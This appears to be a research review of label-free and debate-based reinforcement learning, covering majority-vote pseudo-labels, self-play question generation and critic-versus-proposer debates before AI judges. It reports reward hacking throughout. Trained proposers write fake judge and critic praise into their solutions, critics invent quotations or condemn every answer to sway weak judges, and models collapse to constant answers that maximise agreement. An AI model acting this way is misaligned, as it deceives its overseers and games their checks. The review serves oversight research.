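Long training runs test a training signal more severely than any single comparison, and most of the long runs without labels use votes over independent answers. The best-known method is test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which trains a model on the questions it has to answer. The model produces many responses to each question, and those that give the most common answer earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0. After the model is updated, it produces new responses and votes again.

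*TTRL* (2025) reports that a trained model can outperform the majority vote of the model it started from and nearly match a model trained on the same questions with correct answers. This is possible because the labels can improve as the model does, and practice on one question can help with others.

Like other methods that train on a vote, TTRL reinforces a wrong answer that is more common than the right one, and it can do so even when most of the individual rewards are correct. Suppose that, of ten responses to the restaurant bill, three give $96, one gives the correct $108, and six give six other totals. The pseudo-label is $96, so the three $96 responses get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0. Six of the ten rewards are right, because the six other totals are wrong and get 0. But the average reward is 0.3, so with GRPO's group average as the baseline, each $96 response scores +0.7 and the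 $108 response scores −0.3.

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how this error grows when a popular wrong answer earns reward and then takes a larger share of the next vote. For example, if half the responses give the same wrong answer, 40% give the right one, and each update doubles the winning answer's odds, three updates raise the wrong answer's share to 89% and reduce the right answer's to 9%. The paper proposes checking responses with tools so that an answer cannot win on popularity alone.

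Other remedies use more of the information in the vote. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a majority label discards everything else about the responses, so an answer that wins 17 of 32 votes is treated the same as one that wins 31. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) treats an answer as correct only when agreement is strong, and also marks some answers as wrong to narrow the search. Both ideas would apply to a debate's final vote, but discussion inflates agreement, which is a problem for both.

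*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that several studies have documented failure and collapse in this kind of training, and that researchers lacked a formal account of when the labels are reliable.

### From matching the answer key to collapse

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* examines one of these collapses in detail. It trained Qwen2.5-Math 7B on the majority vote among 32 responses to each question, using 16 questions per step, and compared this with the same training on correct answers. It measured average accuracy on three held-out sets of competition problems.

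For a while, training without labels worked about as well as training with them. When the training questions came from MATH or from past papers of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), both methods reached essentially the same best accuracy, about double that of the untrained model.

However, on DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, the label-free model's accuracy at first rose about as fast as that of the model trained on correct answers. It peaked after roughly 400–600 steps and then fell sharply, while the model trained on correct answers kept improving. At its peak, the label-free model reached about 75% of the other model's final accuracy. At 16 problems a step, 600 steps cover 9,600 problems, so the decline began before the model had seen the whole dataset once. A similar collapse occurred on MATH after more than two passes through the data.

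Just as accuracy fell, agreement among the responses jumped, which raised the reward. The collapsed model wrote almost random text, followed by the same final answer to nearly every question. A model that always gives the same answer earns full reward, because its responses always agree and nothing in the reward requires the answer to depend on the question.

A developer without an answer key would see reward rising and might take it for progress. Another warning sign, which can be measured without labels, was a sharp rise in the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model just as accuracy began to fall. The researchers recommend using a small labelled set to decide when to stop. One per cent of DAPO, about 174 problems, was enough to find a stopping point close to the best one for every test set.

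They also found two ways to avoid the collapse without checking accuracy during training. One was to take all the votes from the original model before training, so that the labels could not drift. This made training much more stable and gave accuracy comparable to the method with changing labels. The other was to train on the easiest third of DAPO, which they could select by how strongly the original model's responses agreed. The model then trained for three passes, around 1,090 steps, without collapsing, and its accuracy was comparable to that of a model trained with correct answers on the full dataset.

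Small datasets are safer for another reason. When the researchers trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the model soon settled on one answer to each, and a group of identical responses provides no further training signal. With a large supply of new questions, the signal continues, so this form of collapse is more likely at the scale that makes training without labels attractive.

Debate training that takes its labels from a vote has the same loophole. Copies of a model that give one answer to every question agree unanimously, and they would find no other answer in one another's responses. Any claim that debate training would reach that state, or after how many steps, is an inference by analogy, because the debate experiments were either too short to show it or kept their labels fixed during each round. MACA, for example, finishes its debates before it trains on them, which was the stable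 arrangement on DAPO. The risk should return gradually if an updated model supplies the labels for many further rounds.

Training can still fail when the labels are fixed. Debate, Train, Evolve trains on finished debates, so its labels are fixed too, but two Llama models lost nearly all their accuracy in its longest runs. Always giving the same answer would have earned them little reward, so they must have failed in some other way.

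### Models that write their own questions

A system that improves indefinitely would eventually need new questions as well as answers. R-Zero tries to supply both with two copies of one model. One copy, the challenger, writes questions, and the other, the solver, learns to match the majority vote over its own answers. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) describes how the copies take turns training with GRPO, each staying fixed while the other trains.

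The challenger's reward for a question is 1 − 2|*p* − ½|, minus a penalty for repetition, where *p* is the share of the solver's answers that match the most common one. Before the penalty, the reward is 1 when half the answers match and 0.2 when 90% do. This keeps the questions near the limit of the solver's ability, but it also favours questions on which the vote is less trustworthy.

R-Zero improves at first and then levels off or declines. According to figures reported in *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), accuracy drops after three or four iterations, and the share of correct pseudo-labels falls from 79% to 63%. *SPICE* attributes such failures partly to errors that build up in both questions and answers, and partly to the two copies of the model having the same knowledge, so that each can give the other little new information.

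The second problem applies when the debaters are copies of one model. Discussion might slow the fall in label quality by catching careless mistakes, but the equal-compute comparisons give no evidence that it would catch mistakes all the copies share. The analogy is weaker for debate experiments that use human-written questions, because those questions don't get harder as the model trains.

### Anchors from outside the model

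Several projects have tried to prevent the plateau by adding information that the model did not produce. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, added a small amount of human data to R-Zero. They used 1% or 5% of WebInstruct, a collection of 232,000 questions and answers from the web. The challenger receives up to five of these examples before it writes a question. The solver trains on both the human questions and the new ones, concentrating on those of medium difficulty.

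The table shows average accuracy (%) on five maths tests and four general reasoning tests. General-Reasoner is a model trained on all of WebInstruct.

| Training | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero, no outside data | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few, 1% of WebInstruct | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% of WebInstruct | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| SPICE, text documents | 51.4 | 55.4 |
| General-Reasoner, all of WebInstruct | 54.3 | 56.0 |

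With about 2,300 human examples, R-Few scored 1.7 points higher than R-Zero on the smaller model and 1.4 points higher on the larger. With about 11,600, the gains were 2.5 and 3.0 points. The larger model then slightly outperformed General-Reasoner, while the smaller one stayed well behind it. Part of the improvement comes from a change in how R-Few's solver chooses its questions rather than from the human data. Yu and colleagues claim only to have delayed the plateau.

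Small differences in the table may not mean much. Both teams ran R-Zero on the 8B model, which scored 62.8% on a set of American Mathematics Competitions problems in one run and 70.0% in the other. The SPICE figures also come from its developers' own tests.

R-Few's human examples include answers but no ratings or preferences, so the method uses ground-truth labels but not human feedback. Debate training could similarly mix a small share of questions with known answers into those labelled by vote. Researchers could also use these questions to detect when the pseudo-labels start to deteriorate. R-Few's results don't establish the right share for debate, since debate labels may go wrong at a different rate.

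SPICE needs no answer key because its challenger reads a passage from one of 20,000 documents, writes a question, and takes the answer from the text. The solver answers without seeing the passage. Early in training, the challenger used a passage about the solar system to ask "What is the diameter of the Moon?" Much later, it used the same passage to write a problem about an alien moon that exactly covers its star during an eclipse. The solver had to work out the distance to the star from the ratio of the two diameters.

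Liu, Jin and colleagues directly compared training the 4B model with and without documents. On a slightly different set of tests, the model scored 43.9% after training with documents and 40.7% after training without them. The challenger can still misread a passage, so the answers may be wrong, but the errors no longer depend only on what the solver has already learned. Giving one debater a document that the others lack could help in a similar way, although the debate would then draw on human writing as well as on the model.

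Running code provides a stricter check than agreement between answers. *Test-Time Self-Play* (Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues, 2026) trains Qwen3 8B for a single hard programming problem by having it write and solve related ones. For example, the target problem might give a list of numbers and ask, for each one, for the largest common divisor of any group of *K* numbers that includes it. A simpler practice problem asks for the largest integer that divides at least *K* numbers in the list. The proposer writes a program for each practice problem, rewrites the problem to fit what the program does, and runs the program to get the correct outputs. The solver earns reward only if its own program produces the same outputs, regardless of how common its answer is.

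This training raised the share of correct submissions by 35 percentage points without any way to check solutions to the target problem. However, the researchers had used the full tests to select problems that the model solved at least once in 512 attempts but less than 70% of the time. The training did not help with problems that the model had almost no chance of solving.

The largest of these systems is Liu, Yu and colleagues' *SPADE* (2026), which combines documents with code and trains models of up to 30 billion parameters. The same model writes small interactive environments as programs, including the rules for reward, and learns to act in them. At the largest size, it scored an average of 5.3 points higher on eight tests than the best result from training on a fixed set of environments. Self-play can therefore work on larger models and on tasks with many steps, at least when a program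 determines the reward.

Debate labels could use this check when a disputed step can be written as a short program, such as a calculation or a claim about what some code returns. The vote would then cover only the remaining steps. This would change the reward, and it would not help when no program can settle any part of the dispute.

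## Training debaters by reinforcement learning before an AI judge

An AI judge can give a verdict when no program can settle a dispute and the answers vary too much for a vote. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*) used a form of DPO to train Llama 3 8B to win such verdicts. Two copies of the model defended opposite answers to a question about a short story, which the judge knew only from the passages they quoted. After training, the judge picked the right answer about 4 percentage points more often. Training a model to persuade the judge without an opponent produced no such improvement. Rebuttals apparently contributed little, because the judge was just as accurate when each side spoke only once and couldn't respond to the other. The experiment also relied on human feedback, since Arnesen and colleagues fine-tuned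 the judge, GPT-4 Turbo, on people's verdicts and the debaters partly on transcripts of people debating.

### The DeepMind experiment

Arnesen and colleagues assigned each debater an answer to defend and measured how well the judge chose between the answers. Kenton and colleagues let the proposer choose its own answer and measured how often that answer was right. The second measure matters more to a developer who will use the model without a debate.

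The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model that had already undergone supervised fine-tuning. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Working alone, the judge solved 66.7% of the validation problems, the half of the collection held out of training. The policy began slightly below that level but soon overtook the judge, so for most of the run a weaker model was judging a stronger one. The same would happen if developers used each generation of models to train the next. In the RLAIF and debate runs, the team used the correct answers only to measure the results.

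The same model learns both to solve problems and to criticise solutions. For each problem, the system picks one turn of the debate at random. It generates any earlier turns once, then samples several versions of the chosen turn and continues each to a verdict. If it picks the critique, all the sampled critiques address the same solution, so differences in their rewards don't come from the quality of the solution. The system trains the model only on the chosen turn, so about half the updates train each role.

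The critic had a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and lost reward in proportion to any excess. The proposer's solution had no word limit.

### What the critic added to accuracy

The table shows the highest accuracy on the validation problems, pooled over the runs of each kind.

| Training | Source of the reward | Runs | Peak accuracy (%) | Lower end of 95% interval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
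| RLAIF | AI judge, no critic | 3 | 72.6 | 71.7 |
| Debate | AI judge, with a critic | 4 | 74.7 | 73.7 |
| RLVR | Answer key | 1 | 77.3 | 75.9 |

Before rounding, RLVR peaked 4.67 points above RLAIF, and debate peaked 2.11 points above RLAIF. Debate therefore recovered 45% of the accuracy that RLAIF lost by using a judge instead of an answer key. That percentage is very uncertain. It would be 23% if debate's true peak were at the lower end of its interval, and 66% if RLVR's were at the lower end of its own. The intervals are probably also too narrow, because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent, a limitation that Kenton and colleagues acknowledge.

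Most of the improvement didn't need a critic. The policy's accuracy started below 66.7%, so RLAIF alone raised it by about 6 points or more, and debate raised it by at least 8. Training with a judge can evidently produce a model that outperforms the judge, even without an opponent to point out mistakes.

Debate and RLAIF differed more after their accuracy peaked. RLAIF's accuracy fell while its reward kept rising, which is usually a sign of reward hacking. Debate's accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed near its peak. Kenton and colleagues consider this stability more important than the two extra points, because stopping training at the peak requires an answer key.

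The win rate can stay steady while both players are still improving, so the team had proposers from one stage of training face critics from slightly earlier and later stages. Critics improved during roughly the first 25% of training, and proposers during the first 40%. After that, neither improved consistently, and they showed no clear sign of cycling through strategies that beat one another in turn.

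Part of debate's stability may come from slower training. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter in the debate runs to keep the two players stable, and only half of each batch trained the model to solve problems. A proposer that changes more slowly takes longer to find the judge's weaknesses. The critic seems to have mattered too, judging by what the players wrote, but an RLAIF run at the same low learning rate would be a fairer comparison.

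### How the judge failed without a critic

Kenton and colleagues measured the quality of the judge's verdicts with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of right answers the judge accepts, TN is the number of wrong answers it rejects, FP is the number of wrong answers it accepts, and FN is the number of right answers it rejects. A perfect judge has an MCC of 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth has an MCC of 0.

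For example, suppose 70 of 100 answers are right. A judge that accepts 63 of those and rejects 21 of the 30 wrong ones has an MCC of 0.61. If the proposer learns to make almost any answer convincing, the judge might accept 68 right answers and 27 wrong ones. The proposer's average reward would rise from 0.72 to 0.95. The judge would still be right 71% of the time, but its MCC would fall to 0.15. MCC also falls when a critic persuades the judge to reject right answers.

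Under RLAIF, the judge's MCC fell steadily as training went on. Under debate, it stayed stable for much longer.

In the RLAIF runs, the proposer learned to impersonate the judge. It wrote comments into its solutions as if they came from the judge or from a critic, although these runs had no critic. It did this about 90% of the time when training was 30% complete, and almost every time by 60%. The judge's explanations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

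One such solution was to a puzzle about a secretary who types letters from the top of a pile. The boss adds nine letters to the pile in numerical order during the day. The secretary has typed letter 8 by lunch, and the question is how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon. The proposer reasoned that any of the first seven letters could still be in the pile, giving 2⁷ = 128 combinations, and assumed that letter 9 always comes next. But the secretary might have typed letter 9 before lunch, or might receive it after typing any number of the others. For each set of *k* letters left from the first seven, there are therefore *k* + 2 possible orders instead of one, and the total is 704. The proposer added an imaginary critic who could find no flaws and an imaginary judge who praised the logic, and remarked "Easy win." The real judge repeated the faulty argument and accepted 128.

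These tricks may spread more easily than mathematical skill. When Kenton and colleagues trained on a fifth of the problems, the model trained with RLVR learned those problems faster but did worse on new ones. The model trained with RLAIF had a much smaller gap between its rewards on training and new problems. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar from one question to the next, while mathematical skills are more specific. If so, even a fairly small number of exploitable problems could teach a model a habit that it uses everywhere.

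### What the players learned from each other

With a critic, the proposer didn't develop the same tricks, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem faulty. In one debate, the problem asked for the smallest possible value of an expression. The proposer calculated a lower limit for a quantity *E*, assumed that *E* could reach it, and got an answer of about 15.86. The critic, limited to 100 words, replied that at this value of *E* an equation in the solution has only one real root, when it needs three. The judge checked the objection, agreed, and rejected the answer. The true minimum is about 15.97, close enough to the proposer's answer that the mistake would have been easy to overlook.

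The critic didn't become honest, however. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did. It learned to point out steps the proposer had skipped, but also to quibble about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. The quibbles sometimes won a few of the eight votes but seldom a majority. In one debate, the critic claimed that a correct solution about logarithms contradicted itself, and the judge worked through the algebra and dismissed the objection.

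The critic's instructions made little difference to how it ended up behaving, because it earned reward only when the judge rejected the solution. In some runs it was instructed to be an "Honest Broker" who confirms correct solutions, and in another to present the strongest evidence against the solution.

Training on reward also overrode the proposer's instructions when Kenton and colleagues told it to give a convincing wrong answer. Accuracy started much lower than in the ordinary runs, but the proposer soon ignored the instruction and accuracy peaked at a similar level, with or without a critic. Solving the problem was apparently an easier way to win than deceiving the judge. They call this a relatively mild test because they didn't try it on a model that had learned to deceive during training.

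Arnesen and colleagues also found that training against an opponent changes what a model learns. Their trained debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story as before training, while the model trained without an opponent quoted less and repeated itself more. The debaters' success with the judge they trained on had a correlation of 0.98 with their success with a different judge, GPT-4o. For the model trained without an opponent, the correlation was 0.51, so some of what it had learned probably worked only on its own judge.

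Other ways of helping the judge did worse than plain RLAIF. Kenton and colleagues had it choose the better of two solutions, but its preference depended on more than correctness, and reward hacking began sooner. Making the proposer write short, numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy, and its accuracy fell quickly after the peak. Preliminary debates against a critic that didn't learn, or with draws allowed, did no better than RLAIF. The team concluded that the critic has to train alongside the proposer.

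### A weaker judge and an extra turn

A judge that can solve most of the problems alone may not need much help from a critic. Kenton and colleagues therefore weakened the judge by switching off its hidden reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. Without a critic, reward hacking then began much sooner. A critique made the judge's verdicts more stable, and letting the proposer rebut the critique made them even more stable. With the rebuttal, proposers trained by the weakened judge were nearly as accurate as those trained by the full judge with a critique alone. A rebuttal did not help the full judge in preliminary tests.

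The debates were less encouraging. In the version without a rebuttal, the critic mostly bluffed. It invented quotations, falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem, and put its accusations in bold type or capitals. This easily swayed the weakened judge. When the proposer could reply, it used the same tactics, but the judge paid more attention to the mathematics. In one case, the critic told the judge to check a derivative closely but didn't say what was wrong with it. The proposer replied that the derivative was correct, and the judge correctly accepted the solution.

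This gives some support to the idea that longer debates help more as the judge becomes weaker relative to the debaters. But the weakened judge was a capable model that was allowed little reasoning. A judge that can't understand the subject might not benefit in the same way.

### A critic trained with correct answers

The critic's reward levelled off early in the main runs, so Kenton and colleagues tested whether correct answers could help the critic improve. They took solutions from a fixed model and trained only the critic. In one experiment, they rewarded the critic for judging correctly whether a solution was right, and it learned to do this reasonably well. In the other, they rewarded it when the judge reached the correct verdict, so it had to defend right solutions and attack wrong ones, and it improved only slowly.

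The model could therefore learn to recognise wrong solutions but had trouble convincing the judge. The judge's verdicts may be too noisy for the critic to learn which arguments work, or the judge may rarely change its first opinion. Kenton and colleagues do not identify the cause, but either problem would limit how much a critic can help.

The rules also make the judge's task harder than checking an argument, because the judge has to decide whether the final answer is right. Even if the critic exposes a faulty step, the answer might still be correct, so the judge may have to solve the problem itself. In one printed transcript, the judge mistakenly recalled that the proposer's answer, 1,024, was the known solution to a competition problem, then recalculated a root and found that the answer couldn't be right.

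### Word limits

The stable results all come from runs that limited the length of the critique. Without a limit, the critic won almost every time because the judge tended to trust longer arguments. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead players to hack the judge unless the rules restrict them.

Runs with limits between 50 and 150 words had similar peak accuracy and developed in similar ways. At 150 words, the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated the game, but the proposer's accuracy remained stable.

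A word limit restricts honest critics as well as misleading ones. A hundred words are often enough to identify one wrong step in a competition problem, but explaining a subtle flaw in a long piece of research could take far more. A longer limit would also give critics more room to mislead the judge. For Kenton and colleagues, an essential next step is to find a way to balance the game without restricting the critic so much.

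### A critic that attacked every solution

Kenton and colleagues compare their results with a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which the critic did learn to exploit the judge. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, and the main judge was Llama 3.1 8B. They debated the harder problems from MATH. In the short version of the game, the proposer gave a solution and the critic responded once. In the long version, the proposer then answered the critique and the critic responded again.

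The proposer's accuracy rose during training. With the Llama judge, both versions of debate did better than training with the judge alone and worse than training with an answer key, the same order as in the DeepMind experiment. But these results come from a single random seed, and the researchers put more work into the debate prompts than into those for the judge-only comparison.

The judge's verdicts got much worse. In the long version, after about 50 training steps, the Llama judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emphatic language. It would first agree that the solution appeared correct, then declare it wrong in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. When Qwen3-30B was the judge, the same problem developed more slowly, and the training methods differed little in accuracy.

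A proposer can keep improving even when the judge rejects most of its correct solutions. Like GRPO, the training method scores each solution against the group's average. Suppose half the solutions are right, and the judge gives right ones an average reward of 0.2 and wrong ones 0.05. The group's average is 0.125, so right solutions score +0.075 on average and wrong ones −0.075. Training still favours the right ones, but the difference is small, and random variation in the verdicts can hide it. If the critic won every debate, the difference would vanish. A rise in accuracy over a short run is therefore weak evidence that accuracy would keep rising in a longer one.

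### Why the two critics behaved differently

The difficulty of the problems probably explains part of the difference. According to Kenton and colleagues, Qwen3-30B could already solve most of its problems before training, and the judging was also too easy. If 95% of solutions are right, a critic that persuades the judge to reject only the wrong ones wins 5% of the time, so it has much to gain from attacking correct solutions. In the DeepMind debates, between a quarter and a third of the solutions were wrong for most of training, so a critic could win more often by finding real errors.

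The Qwen critic could also write several times as much as the DeepMind critic, since each piece of text in its experiment could contain up to 768 tokens, or roughly 500 words. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the other team set such a short limit on the debaters' reasoning because the problems would otherwise have been too easy for them.

The order of the turns can't be the whole explanation. Speaking last let the Qwen critic change its position after the proposer's final reply, but the critic also spoke last in the main DeepMind experiment, where the judge's verdicts remained stable. Speaking last seems to be a bigger advantage when the judge is weak. With a weaker judge, the DeepMind critic also started bluffing, and giving the proposer the last word improved the verdicts.

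The full Flash Lite judge was also more capable than Llama 3.1 8B and worked through the algebra before giving a verdict. But a better judge doesn't always prevent the decline, since using Qwen3-30B as the judge only slowed it.

The two experiments differ in all these ways, so comparing them can't show which difference matters most. Rerunning the Qwen debates with a 100-word limit would test one difference directly. Another useful test would keep the DeepMind rules but use easier problems, where an honest critic would seldom win.

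### An attempt at prover-estimator debate

Guan and Hou tried to train models to play the prover-estimator game on multiple-choice questions about long stories. In this game, the estimator estimates the probability that each of the prover's smaller claims is true. Their main experiment used Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters for both players.

Two stronger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, made the final decision on whether claims were true, by majority vote over several checks. The estimator was trained to match their labels, so even a success would have been partly distillation from stronger models rather than self-improvement.

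Training penalized the estimator on each claim by the Brier score, (*y* − *p*)², where *p* is its estimate of the probability that the claim is true, and *y* is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. An estimator that always estimates 50% scores 0.25 on every claim. Training did not steadily improve the score, and the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover's average reward was mostly negative. In a printed debate between models with 3 billion parameters, the prover's smaller claims had little to do with the claim it was supposed to support, and the estimates stayed close to 50%.

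Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a structural mismatch between the game's incentives and gradient-based training. A simpler explanation is that the prover hardly learned anything. Its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model stayed almost flat, and the system updated it only once every five iterations, or at most 20 times in a run of 100. Such a prover can't have learned to exploit the estimator, so the result provides little evidence about the strategies that successful training would produce.

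Guan and Hou also tried models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, without clear improvement. The 8B model took four days to complete 120 iterations, so this was also a short test. They say their results don't refute the protocol, and they list small models and shallow debates among the likely reasons for the failure. They suggest teaching the estimator to give reliable probabilities before it plays against a prover. The prover would also need to start with some ability to break a claim into relevant parts, since the training did not teach this directly.

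### Helping a weak model supervise a stronger one

Debate can also help a weak model label training data for a stronger one. In *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (2024), two models argue for and against a proposed answer to a science question. After several rounds, the weak model reads their final arguments and decides whether the answer is right. The stronger model then trains on the weak model's labels.

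Lang and colleagues (2025) instead use debate to improve the weak model. They fine-tune it on data that the strong debaters generate, whereas the DeepMind judge never changes. Fine-tuning a supervisor this way could help it keep up with the model it is training, but the supervisor could also learn the debaters' mistakes and would then be less likely to notice them.

### Choosing the rules with an answer key

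Kenton and colleagues compared versions of their game by the proposer's accuracy and the judge's MCC, both of which require an answer key. They also used the key to find each run's peak. Needing the key for this matters less for debate than for RLAIF, because debate's accuracy stayed near its peak.

Developers could notice some failures without labels. They would see from the rewards that a critic was winning almost every debate, and anyone reading the solutions would spot the comments from an imaginary judge. But if a critic wins 60% of its debates, developers can't tell from the rewards whether it is finding errors or inventing them.

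On a task without known answers, a developer could start with the rules that worked for maths. But the right word limit depends on how many words an honest criticism needs and how easily the judge is misled, and both may differ in another subject.

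## Selection experiments that stand in for debate training

When a debate training run stalls, it is hard to tell whether the cause is the rules, the learning rate, or one of the two players, since both were changing at the same time. Some researchers therefore use best-of-N, a method that samples many outputs and keeps the one the judge scores highest, without changing the model's weights. Like training, this makes outputs that the judge favours more common, but researchers can apply it to one player at a time and choose how strongly.

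Arcadia Alignment, an AI safety research group, used best-of-N in 2026 to compare three games. In the simplest, the judge scores the proposer's solution alone, as in RLAIF. The second game adds a critique, and the third adds a critique followed by a rebuttal from the proposer.

### A tree of debates

For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution, and 20 rebuttals to each critique, which makes 50,000 complete debates. A smaller open model, Qwen3.6-35B, judges each debate by answering "yes" or "no" to whether the solution is correct. The proposer's score is the probability the judge gives to "yes", divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

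The debaters' text costs about $500 per question and the judging about $3, so 28 questions cost roughly $14,000. That is cheap for work with a frontier model, but far more than the roughly $250 cost of each training run in which Qwen3-30B debated before a Llama judge. However, outside researchers can't update Sonnet's weights, and they can reuse a finished tree of debates to make either player stronger or weaker by recalculating, without sampling anything new.

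The calculation starts by ranking *N* items by score, with rank *N* the highest. Best-of-*n* draws *n* of them at random, allowing repeats, and keeps the highest-ranked. The chance that it keeps the item of rank *r* is

(*r*/*N*)^*n* − ((*r* − 1)/*N*)^*n*

The first term is the chance that every draw has rank *r* or lower. The second removes the cases in which every draw ranks below *r*. With 50 solutions and *n* = 1, each solution has a 2% chance of being selected. With *n* = 10, the top solution has an 18% chance, while the top five have a combined chance of 65% and the bottom 25 have 0.1%.

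The same formula applies to the critic, but with the ranking reversed, because lower judge scores are better for the critic. Arcadia Alignment applies the formula to the critiques first and then to the solutions. For each solution, the formula gives every critique a weight, and the weighted average of the judge's scores becomes the solution's value. The formula then ranks the solutions by value and gives each a weight for the proposer. The proposer's accuracy is the total weight on correct solutions.

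A tree with two solutions to the restaurant bill and two critiques of each is small enough to work through by hand. The scores are invented.

| Solution | Judge alone | After a weak critique | After a strong critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| $108 (correct) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| $96 (wrong) | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.50 |

With two items and *n* = 2, the formula gives the preferred item a weight of 1 − (1/2)² = 3/4. Without a critic, the judge prefers $96, so selection lowers the proposer's accuracy from 50% to 25%. With a critic that picks between the two critiques at random, the values are 0.70 for $108 and 0.725 for $96, so accuracy stays at 25%. A best-of-2 critic puts three quarters of its weight on the strong critique. The values become 0.65 for $108 and about 0.61 for $96, so the judge now prefers $108 and accuracy rises to 75%.

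If the weak critique had lowered the value for $96 to 0.85, the random critic would have given it 0.675, already below the 0.70 for $108, and accuracy would have been 75% without any selection of critiques. A stronger critic would widen the gap between the two values but would not raise accuracy, because selection depends only on the order of the solutions, which would already be right.

### Adding a critic and a rebuttal

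The 28 questions come from LiveCodeBench (programming problems), miniF2F-Lean (mathematical proofs that a computer can check) and ARC-AGI-1 (puzzles about coloured grids). To leave room for improvement, Arcadia Alignment chose questions that Sonnet answered correctly in one to four of eight attempts.

Selecting solutions by the judge's score alone raised accuracy on ARC-AGI-1 by about 20 percentage points. On LiveCodeBench, the same method led the judge to accept more solutions while fewer of them were correct, as happens in reward hacking. Adding a critic on code and Lean made the judge accept fewer solutions and raised the accuracy of those selected.

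Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI-1. On Lean, it lowered accuracy and raised the proposer's win rate, so it seems to have helped the proposer win with wrong proofs.

Critiques add text, so Arcadia Alignment tested whether the proposer would do as well by thinking for longer. It let Sonnet reason before answering, for as many tokens as the longest critique and rebuttal combined. Debate still did better on code and ARC-AGI-1, but the extra reasoning did better on Lean, which fits the idea that writing a proof depends more on a long chain of steps than on an opponent.

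### Stronger critiques made no measurable difference

On all three sets, accuracy was about the same with a best-of-10 critic as with an unselected one, and likewise for rebuttals. This result held with other debaters and judges and on 30 randomly chosen questions. On LiveCodeBench, it also held when the judge could reason before giving its verdict.

This matters for claims about self-play, the idea that proposer and critic improve by training against each other. If an unselected critic gives the full benefit, debate outperforming RLAIF shows that a critic helps, but not that the critic needs to learn. Only a comparison with a fixed critic can show whether it does. In DeepMind's preliminary tests, a fixed critic did no better than RLAIF.

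The two results are compatible. Arcadia Alignment's critics were "forbidden from conceding" by their prompt, so they were combative from the start, while the DeepMind critic became combative during training. Even without selection, the tree also averages the judge's scores over all 50 critiques of a solution rather than relying on one. A follow-up analysis, posted as a comment on the report, found that this averaging had a large effect, while choosing the most damaging critiques had little effect except on LiveCodeBench with a rebuttal. Ordinary reinforcement learning samples far fewer than 50 critiques of each solution, so a fixed critic would give a noisier reward there than in the tree.

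The experiment could also have missed a modest benefit. A mildly selected critic barely changes the order of the solutions. A strongly selected one could change it more, but the estimate becomes noisier because most of the weight falls on a few critiques. By the formula, a best-of-10 estimate from 50 critiques is roughly as noisy as a plain average of ten. The experiment also used only ten LiveCodeBench questions, so going from always wrong to always right on one moves the average by ten points. With rebuttals, stronger critiques seemed to help slightly on code, but the confidence interval included zero. Arcadia Alignment calls the question open and suggests trying harder problems or much stronger selection of the proposer.

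Stronger critiques did raise accuracy on five of the ten programming problems, because they were more likely to include an input on which the program fails. In one of these problems, the program has to compute the average number of steps a random walker takes to visit every point of a star-shaped network with *N* arms of length *M*, starting at the centre. The proposer guessed the formula *NM*(*NM* + *N* − 1) because it matched the one example given. In a weak critique, the critic calculated an average of 6 for two arms of length 1 and noted that the formula agreed. The judge gave that solution a score of 0.59. In a strong critique, the critic calculated 4 for the same case and declared the formula wrong, and the score fell to 0.

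Both critiques got the sum wrong. The walker takes one step to reach an end, one to return to the centre, and three on average to reach the other end, so the true average is 5. The last part takes three steps because each time the walker leaves the centre, it has an even chance of going back to the end it has already visited, which adds two steps. The formula does fail on this case, so the judge was right to reject the solution, but it relied on a false calculation. A judge that accepts false counterexamples to wrong programs may also accept them against correct programs.

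On another problem, even the strongest critiques contained no working counterexample, and selecting them lowered accuracy. When the critic can't find the error, selection can only favor critiques that are more persuasive.

### Exploits that selection can't produce

Best-of-N treats each question separately, so a trick that fools the judge on one question does not become more likely on the next. In training, such a trick can spread because the updates change weights that the model uses on every question. Selection would not have shown this happening with the DeepMind proposer's imaginary praise or the Qwen critic's blanket condemnation. It may therefore underestimate both the need for a critic and the damage a trained critic can do.

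Selection also has little effect on rare behaviours, because they seldom appear among the samples. If the model impersonates the judge once in 10,000 attempts, a set of 50 solutions has only a 0.5% chance of including an example. The formula also implies that best-of-10 can make any output at most ten times as likely as before. Training can make a behaviour that almost never happens occur nearly every time, through many small updates to the weights.

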